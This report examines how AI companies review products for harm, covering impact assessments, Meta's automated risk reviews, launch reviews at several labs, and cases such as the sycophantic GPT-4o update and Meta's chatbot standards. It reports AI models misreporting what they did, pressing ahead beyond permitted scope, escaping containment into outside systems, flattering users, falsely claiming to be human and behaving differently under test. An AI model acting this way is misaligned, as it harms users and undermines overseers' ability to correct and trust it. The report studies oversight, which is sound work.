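AI can at least help teams start listing possible harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that pairs each stakeholder with common ways AI goes wrong, then has crowd workers and a language model describe the harm that might follow. It produced 4,113 harms for five scenarios, and the crowd and the model together came up with more varied examples than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals tried it and found harms and stakeholders they thought they would have missed. But reviewing harms can be just as demanding as thinking them up, so the tool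 may only replace one task with another, and a team with 800 possible harms to read could well overlook an important one.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a similar tool, *Farsight*, which shows people news of relevant AI incidents and possible harms while they are writing prompts for a new application. In a study of 42 people who prototype AI applications, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. This suggests that people learn something from the tool and don't just copy its list, but it doesn't show whether the tool changes what they build.

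Meta already uses AI to prefill key documents for its risk reviews and point teams to the requirements that apply, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026). Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, reports "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate or count of harms found. If an AI prefilled the chatbot's form from the product plan, it would write "adults", as a person would, but faster. If it could also read the usage data, it might write "teenagers" before any engineer had to decide whether to speak up.

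The only evidence on whether assessments change products comes from companies' own reports. Companies describe improvements, as Protti does, or count their reviews, as Microsoft does, but a count of reviews doesn't show how many products became safer. No published study seems to compare assessed products with similar unassessed ones. Such a study would be hard to do because companies choose which products to examine closely, and a harm that an assessment prevents leaves little evidence.

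### Why a completed form may change little

Only the company that builds a system knows enough to assess it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that this gives companies much discretion, which they will tend to use to protect their profits and limit their liability. At the chatbot company, a lawyer might advise the team not to write "teenagers" on the form because a court could later order the company to hand it over. The lawyer's worry is realistic, since New Mexico is using internal messages in its case against Meta.

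Impact assessments are also hard to time. Before development starts, the team can't know how training will change the chatbot's manner. By the time it does know, the company has spent the money and set the release date, so a recommendation to start again would be unwelcome. Microsoft addresses this by having teams update the assessment form before each release stage, which helps if someone reconsiders the answers.

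An assessment also misses harms that don't fit its categories. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Moss, Watkins and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes harms, which people suffer, from "impacts", which assessors define and measure. For example, if the chatbot team measures harm by how many users report distress, a teenager who is happy with the chatbot but has stopped calling her friends would count as a success. Moss and colleagues also argue that a company is accountable only if some outside body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Microsoft's form includes a method and a timetable, but no step at which the people affected can read the result or seek a remedy.

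Finally, a completed form can take the place of a decision. The reviewers comment, the product manager confirms that the form is complete, and the project proceeds, although nobody has decided that the remaining risk to teenagers is acceptable. If the harm later becomes public, the company can produce the form as proof that it took care.

Selbst nevertheless thinks assessments are worth having because they also create a record, which can be useful even if companies comply badly. For example, a regulator could use a form that says "adults only" if it was dated months after the engineers first saw homework questions in the logs. Outsiders sometimes obtain these documents. The New Zealand website FYI, which handles official information requests, hosts a completed *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* for a chatbot that the government agency Callaghan Innovation planned to pilot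 on its own website. In it, the agency listed fluent spoken Māori only as a possible future feature.

This is a good reason to require forms, but it does little to protect the teenagers who use the chatbot in the meantime. It also conflicts with the aim of finding harms early, because the more useful a form would be to a court, the more careful the team will be about what it admits.

### Meta automates its risk assessments

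Until 2025, human risk assessors had to approve Meta's product updates before they were sent to billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an investigation for the broadcaster NPR based on internal documents, reported that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself would then verify that it had met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, for instance if the risks were new or the team wanted more feedback.

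Protti told staff the aim was to "simplify decision-making". Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for novel and complex issues, and auditing the automated decisions. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people checked the results. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in areas few people would call low-risk, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

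Current and former staff objected. A former executive said that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, created higher risks. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers were there to provide a human view of how things can go wrong. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company mainly judges them on other things. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Two of the former employees spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals.

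Fennessy and Sherman (2025) discussed the plan in *Meta's risk evolution*, ten days after NPR's report. Caitlin Fennessy works for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Rob Sherman was Meta's deputy chief privacy officer. According to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Sherman complained of mischaracterisations and insisted that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and staff take over any issue that the software flags or the rules don't cover. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said that the process would apply to youth protection and AI governance from the start.

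In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation (The Week, *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, 2025). AI would review low-risk updates, subject to a later human audit, and people would still review high or novel risks. In March 2026 Protti wrote that Meta conducted tens of thousands of reviews a year and that in most cases AI did a "first pass", with experts checking its accuracy. He didn't say what share of the reviews Meta had automated. A congressional letter to Meta in August, published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026), repeated the concerns of staff and the figure of up to 90% from the internal documents.

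The news site The Information reported, according to EMARKETER, that Meta's privacy teams might also lose their authority over decisions to delay launches. This could matter more than the automation, because a reviewer who found a serious problem would then have to persuade the product team to wait.

The dispute about whether people or AI make the decisions is partly about what counts as deciding. If people write a rule and software applies it to a thousand products, people have chosen the rule, but nobody has thought about each product. That may be fine for data deletion, the example Sherman gave. Human review can fail too. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta staff had approved chatbot standards that permitted romantic conversations with children. But a human reviewer can ask a question that isn't on the questionnaire. Microsoft now uses a similar system, in which employees answer a few factual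 questions and software selects the requirements, and it has added quality controls to check that the assessments fit the product. Both systems need accurate answers to apply the right rules. A product team at Meta can ask for a human review, but a team that has answered "adults" would see no reason to.

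## Design and launch reviews

A team that has written "adults" on its questionnaire has no reason to ask for a human review, so a company that wants one has to let someone else start it. In a design review, people outside the product team look at the plan while it is still easy to change. In a launch review, they look at the finished product. At the chatbot company, design reviewers could question whether the product needs long-term memory. Launch reviewers would see the version in which 6% of replies to a goodbye are pleas for the user to stay, perhaps a week before release.

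### How a review runs

A review needs a trigger, which may be a type of product, such as any new model, or an answer on a form, as with Microsoft's three questions about serious harm. Updates are harder to catch. The chatbot is already on the market, and its product manager could honestly describe the warmer version as a change of tone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers safety for models that could cause severe harm, has a sensible solution. It applies to new frontier models, significant new features and any smaller update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable. In unclear cases, the reviewers decide whether the rules apply, so a team can't skip the review by calling its update minor.

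Reviewers need evidence, and the product team usually has most of it, including the impact assessment, the test results and the list of planned safeguards. Reviewers who see only this material know only what the team chose to write down. They can judge the product much better if they can also run their own tests, read the usage data, and question engineers without the product manager in the room.

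A reviewer from the chatbot's own division would understand the product quickly but might share the division's revenue target. A reviewer from the legal or security department has less to lose from a delay but needs longer to see what matters, and there may not be time for that in the last week before launch.

The reviewers can then approve the product, approve it with conditions, delay it until the team fixes something, or refuse it. Conditions are attractive because each side gets part of what it wants. The chatbot's reviewers might allow the warm version for users whose age the company has verified, and keep the old version for everyone else until the new one passes the goodbye test. But somebody has to check after launch that the team is meeting the conditions, and by then the reviewers are busy with another product.

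A more senior person can usually overrule the reviewers. An executive who does so takes much more personal risk if she has to send the board her written reasons than if she can simply go ahead.

### Microsoft's sensitive uses review

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI handles the cases that the impact assessment form flags. The office is outside the product divisions. It reviews each case with the team involved, brings in specialists from elsewhere in the company, and can take the hardest cases to senior executives.

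A review can end in conditional approval or refusal. Microsoft approved Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic version of a real person's voice, but customers have to apply for access and get consent from the person whose voice they copy. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian law enforcement agency, which wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras. Microsoft feared that the software would lead officers to stop innocent women and people from minorities too often, because its developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men.

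The office's caseload has grown from about 300 submissions in 2023, by Microsoft's count, to more than 450 reviews in the year to June 2026, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. It would be more useful to know how many of the 450 reviews ended in refusal, or in conditions that the product team had argued against.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, has a narrower job and more detailed rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, it deals with three kinds of AI capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles persuasion and emotional well-being under other policies, so the group would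 not be responsible for reviewing a companion chatbot that cut teenagers off from their friends, even if it did badly on the goodbye test.

For a model within the remit, the review has two stages. In the first, the company measures what the model can do. Testers use the best tools available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the result as a minimum, since somebody may later find a better technique. The group receives the results in a "Capabilities Report". It can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as having outside experts try to misuse the model.

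OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer networks. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. In cyber security, this could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards for such a model even during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

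If a model crosses a threshold, the review moves to its second stage. Staff write a "Safeguards Report", which lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each one, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then chooses among three responses:

- It can recommend release.
- It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work.
- It can find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones, or a more limited release.

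The list doesn't include outright refusal, though the third response would amount to refusal if no available safeguard was good enough. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms, so it decides whether a member who repeatedly recommends delay serves a second year. It appoints the chair too, who settles the group's position if members disagree. Leadership can decide without the group taking part, so that the group can't "filibuster", or block a launch by withholding its view.

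The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review executives' decisions, which the board can reverse. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured terms that let the committee halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Of the arrangements described here, this one gives the clearest authority to stop a release. But the committee's directors don't run the tests, and they depend on executives for much of what they know.

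OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, is firmer about deployment decisions. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The framework defines harm more broadly too, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking this one could have legal consequences. But OpenAI still decides how much risk is acceptable, and consulting outside experts is optional.

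### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives much of the reviewing role to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and decides with the chief executive whether a model's risks are acceptable. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the role in 2024. The board approves changes to the policy and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors.

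Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, gave the decision-makers more discretion. Earlier versions committed the company to hold back a model if it lacked the specified safeguards. The new version drops that commitment as a general rule and relies more on regular published reports in which Anthropic sets out the risks and argues that they are acceptable. Anthropic reasoned that its stopping would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. This may be true, but it makes the officer's job harder, because an officer who can't cite a fixed rule has to persuade colleagues to hold a model back, possibly in the week of the launch.

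Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by senior managers, checks research, projects and partnerships against the company's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very powerful systems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets warning levels for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, staff write a plan to address the risk, and a suitable body reviews and approves it. The framework lists both councils and a Google-wide compliance council as examples of such bodies. The power to approve a plan implies the power to reject it, but it is less clear which council would act in a given case or whether an executive could overrule its decision.

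| Reviewer | Independence | Access to evidence | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Employees outside the product divisions | The team's form and whatever else the office asks for | Can set requirements; senior executives can settle the hardest cases |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders whom top management appoints each year | Detailed test and safeguard reports; can request more tests and outside opinions | None |
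| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board members | Mostly reports from executives | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | A senior insider | Direct access to the company's tests | Shares the decision with the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Senior insiders | Plans and assessments by company researchers | Can approve or reject plans; the procedure after a rejection is unclear |

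Reviewers who are more independent of a company tend to have less access to evidence. The people who know the tests best are insiders whose careers and shares depend on the company. OpenAI's directors are less involved in the launch, but they learn about a problem only if someone below them reports it.

### What people who do this work report

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, who described the eight review boards mentioned earlier, interviewed 17 technical staff at companies, government bodies, universities and nonprofits. Review was most established in finance and health care, where regulators had long required organisations to check models or protect patients. The study ranks review boards among the more effective internal safeguards. Boards did best when senior leaders supported them and they were part of the organisation's existing procedures. The biggest obstacle was money. These are the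 impressions of a small group, few of whom can speak for companies that build the most capable models.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), by Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, helps explain how ethics staff work without the power to decide. It draws on interviews with 26 professionals who worked on AI ethics in industry. These staff didn't own any product and could rarely give product teams orders, so they looked for opportunities to influence them. They built tools and procedures that many teams could reuse, and presented their concerns as preparation for coming regulation or as a matter of product quality.

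This led to some changes, but it also limited what they could raise. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. In the chatbot review, an ethics specialist could describe the begging replies as a quality defect, and the team would probably fix them. She would find it much harder to ask whether the company should offer an artificial friend to lonely fourteen-year-olds at all, because doing so is neither a defect nor, in most places, illegal.

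A company could try to avoid these weaknesses when it sets up a board. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2024) covers five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and its resources. The paper lists options for each choice and discusses how they would affect the board's ability to reduce risk, but it doesn't prescribe one best design.

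A mistake in one of these choices can undo the benefit of another. A board with binding decisions but no staff has to accept the product team's account of the product. A legally separate board is harder for executives to pressure, but the company may be slower to show it confidential test results. A dispute over membership alone can end a board. In 2019, Google cancelled an outside advisory council little more than a week after announcing it because employees objected to one of the members. The chatbot company could start modestly, with three reviewers whose bonuses don't depend on the launch, a written right to see usage data, and a budget for their own tests.

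### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Reviews rarely stop a major release publicly. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story, attributed the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

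Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely and had got worse at both telling users truthfully what it had or hadn't done and what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to external tools and services even if using them might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together, because a user can't easily correct an agent that oversteps its instructions if it also misreports what it did.

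Under the Preparedness Framework, the final decision belonged to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee, and Jain explained it publicly. The published accounts credit the researchers who raised concerns, and it isn't clear what part, if any, the Safety Advisory Group played. Jain also said that OpenAI wants its model development to be safe inside the company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

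This is good evidence that a large developer can stop a flagship product at a late stage because of its staff's test results. The timing was bad for OpenAI, as the announcement came a day before its annual developer conference. The case is weaker evidence that an ordinary review would do the same, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure, and releasing a model that overstepped its instructions would have been especially damaging that month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the events since July: two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers; another had got into a database of Australia's health system; and Anthropic's leaders had called on the industry to slow down, an idea Altman had backed.

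On August 18, OpenAI disclosed early evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cyber security. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and began preparing a new version of its safety rules.

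The break-in at Hugging Face also exposed a limit of launch reviews. The models involved were still in testing, and a review just before release comes too late to prevent harm during testing. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

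In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out requirements for all three stages of a model's life (research, internal use and public release) and said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. A news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research workloads, the company also has a mechanism to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, a speed that someone supervising a training run might need but a launch reviewer never does.

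GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026), so the delay to the Astra line was short. OpenAI may have fixed the problems quickly. But Kanchwala notes that the Journal's report did not identify the two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on. Without knowing the tests and the pass mark, outsiders can't check whether the later model met the standard that the earlier one missed.

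OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cyber security, and the UK AI Security Institute concluded in December that its own tests supported that rating. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating halts development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it can lift the halt by completing its own document. This may be reasonable, since nobody else knows the models as well, but it makes the rule's strictness depend on the people who revise it.

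Reviewers also rely on imperfect evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, and explains where each falls short. For example, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that somebody had thought to run and that it had not learned to pass for the wrong reasons, but a model that deceived more cautiously might have gone undetected.

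### The end of the Preparedness team

In August 2026, the month before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks from its models. It reassigned the team's duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, links the news to worries about weaker oversight while the company was preparing to go public and losing senior staff.

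OpenAI publicly described itself that month as putting more effort into safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources toward safety when it paused frontier training. Both reports can be accurate, since a company can spend more on safety while closing the team that specialised in part of it.

Under the written rules, the review could continue as before. The Preparedness Framework assigns decisions to the Safety Advisory Group and to executives, who don't need a separate Preparedness team. But the group depends on reports written by others. If the staff who test for biological or cyber risks now answer to managers with release dates, they may feel pressure to reach convenient conclusions. The move could also improve their work, because colleagues who train the models would tell them about problems sooner. Much depends on who now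 sets their priorities and judges their performance.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's researchers could still raise concerns and stop a launch a month later. But they stopped it over dishonesty and overstepping, while the Preparedness team's special concern was catastrophic misuse. A company could get stricter about one and laxer about the other.

### Should reviewers hold a veto?

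At most of these companies, reviewers advise an executive, who makes the decision. There are decent reasons for this. Somebody has to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, including those people would go without if the company waited. Reviewers are badly placed to do this because they get blamed for a harmful launch but get no credit for a useful one, so they may refuse too much if they have a veto.

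A veto could also tempt executives to appoint a reviewer who won't use it. An adviser can be blunt because her opinion doesn't stop a launch on its own. Product teams, too, would have more reason to keep their work away from a reviewer who could block it, for instance by describing a new companion as a change of tone. And a committee with a veto can block a product just by failing to reach a decision, a problem that OpenAI's rule against filibusters addresses.

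The argument for giving reviewers a veto is that the executive who decides on a launch has reasons to favor it. She answers for revenue and has often announced the launch date herself. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had asked managers for delays without success. Overruling an adviser is easy, and if nobody records the disagreement, the board may never learn of it. If a chatbot harms teenagers, they and their families bear most of the consequences, while the company keeps the subscription revenue. Even a sincere executive can therefore find the arguments for launching more convincing than she would if the harm fell on her.

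The worry that reviewers will be overcautious is a good argument against giving them an unlimited veto. The company could still block launches by default until the reviewers approve them or a named executive overrides the reviewers in writing. The override would include space for the reviewers to reply, and a copy would go to the board. The executive would keep the final decision but be accountable for it. A deadline would prevent the reviewers from blocking a launch by delaying their decision.

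A company can also agree on stopping conditions in advance. The chatbot team set its limit at 1% before anyone knew the result, when nobody had a reason to prefer a looser one. If only the reviewers can change the limit, the product manager can't raise it to 10% in the last week, and the reviewers can't invent a new objection. This works only for harms the team foresaw and could measure. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of that kind, and such a rule might well have stopped it without an argument.

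For most products, a default of "no" with a recorded override seems better, because a mistaken launch or a mistaken refusal can usually be corrected. The argument for a full veto is stronger where a mistake could kill many people and the company couldn't undo it by withdrawing the product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has that power. The GPT-6.1 Astra case doesn't show whether the committee would use it, because the executives had already decided to stop. The committee would face a harder test if a chief executive wanted to launch within days and its part-time directors had only his staff's reports to go on.

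## Why reviews miss or overrule what staff know

A review can go wrong even if everyone follows the procedure. In April 2025 OpenAI reviewed an update to ChatGPT and released it, although its testers had doubts. Meta's lawyers, policy staff and engineers approved rules that let chatbots flirt with children. Microsoft investigated how the Israeli military used its technology, found no wrongdoing, and withdrew some services four months later. OpenAI kept building an erotic version of ChatGPT after its advisers unanimously objected, though it dropped the plan before release.

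### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users started as one of many versions of GPT-4o, then the default model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, engineers kept the handful of versions that scored best on intelligence and safety. One version, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

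HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for the hands-on testing that OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval at the expense of everything else.

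OpenAI gives a different account of this part, saying that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Some testers worried more about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the testers named the problem among themselves but the people deciding on the launch heard only the vaguer complaint.

OpenAI's managers asked whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and they chose to launch it. The update looked fine on everything the review measured, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

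OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user metrics looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, and said it might let volunteers try some updates early.

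These are sensible changes, but the March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and the March version was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, so it probably explains few of these cases, and a crisis during a conversation may have other causes. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less. By October, work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of unsatisfactory answers by 65–80%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive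 conversations* (2025).

### Meta's standards for chatbots

At OpenAI, the reviewers had no test for the harm. At Meta, the rules classed the harm as acceptable.

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" runs to more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors use it to decide which answers are acceptable when they build and train the company's chatbots. Jeff Horwitz revealed its contents in two Reuters articles on August 14, 2025, which appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, approved the standards.

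These standards allowed a chatbot to flirt with a fourteen-year-old, so anyone testing against them would have had to pass a chatbot that did. More thorough testing would have only made the tester more confident in that result.

Besides the head of child safety policy, other senior staff at Meta foresaw problems with the companions. Reuters reported, from internal messages in New Mexico's lawsuit, that Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed in early 2024 that staff should push to stop adults from creating underage romantic companions. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations, and asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". A summary of a February 2024 meeting records Mark Zuckerberg's view that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed". Two people told Horwitz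 that Zuckerberg also scolded product managers that year for moving too cautiously, and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on Zuckerberg's instructions, and it rejects New Mexico's account of the messages.

The passage about children may have got through because nobody who approved the 200-page document read it closely. Meta's explanation suggests this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that other rules banned sexualised role play between adults and minors. But someone wrote sample dialogue and chose an age limit, which looks more like a decision than a slip. One careful reader could have caught the passage if the approvers had overlooked it, but would have needed the power to overrule them if they had read and accepted it.

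Meta removed the passages in August 2025, after Reuters asked about them. In a letter, Senator Edward J. Markey's office cited the timing as evidence that Meta has no regard for child safety, and noted that Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023. At the time of the Reuters reports, Meta hadn't changed the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role play with adults.

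In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had been impaired since a stroke, set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. It had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman and had given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later. Meta's standards placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people, so a reviewer applying them would have had no reason to object.

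### Microsoft's reviews of the Israeli military

Microsoft's case concerns how a customer used existing products, which no review before launch could have settled. On May 15, 2025, Microsoft (2025) responded to concerns from employees and the public that Israel's military was using its Azure cloud and AI to harm civilians in Gaza. The company had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, it reported "no evidence to date" that its technology had been used to target or harm people there, and no sign that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

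In the same statement, Microsoft admitted that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies provide. The reviews covered neither, so their finding of "no evidence" was weaker than it appeared.

In a joint investigation published on August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Azure, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The agency, Unit 8200, had built a system that could analyse millions of Palestinian phone calls a day, according to SC Media. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15 the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy.

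In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees on September 25 that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

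This is only part of the explanation, because the second review didn't open the customer's files either. It relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, some of which must have existed in May. The newspaper's allegation was much more specific than the earlier ones, so the reviewers probably knew what to look for. Microsoft's statements don't show whether the first reviewers saw the storage records and missed their significance, or never asked for them.

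Employees had meanwhile been protesting. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Cuts Israeli Defence Services Over Gaza Surveillance* reports that some gathered outside the lakeside homes of top executives. In the spring of 2025 Microsoft dismissed employees who had interrupted company events, citing misconduct. In late August it dismissed four more over protests on its premises; two of them had joined a sit-in at Smith's office. It said the four had seriously breached company policies and the demonstrations had created safety concerns.

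The protests may have helped bring about the first review, since Microsoft cited employees' concerns as one reason for it. The protesters don't seem to have supplied the missing facts, which Smith says came from the press and the company's own records. A protester in Washington state was unlikely to know what Unit 8200 kept in a Dutch data centre.

Even then, the remedy was narrow. Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel, and later gave staff a channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. The surveillance could also continue without Microsoft. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

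### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI set up a council of outside specialists in October 2025 to help it understand how its products affect people's emotions and mental health. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI describes their role as "to advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI. That month Altman also announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He told critics that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025) and compared the plan to age limits on films. The company told the Times that it would ask the new council how erotica affects users' well-being, a question it had not answered before announcing the feature.

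OpenAI's staff had already argued in 2020 over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with these chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

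Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

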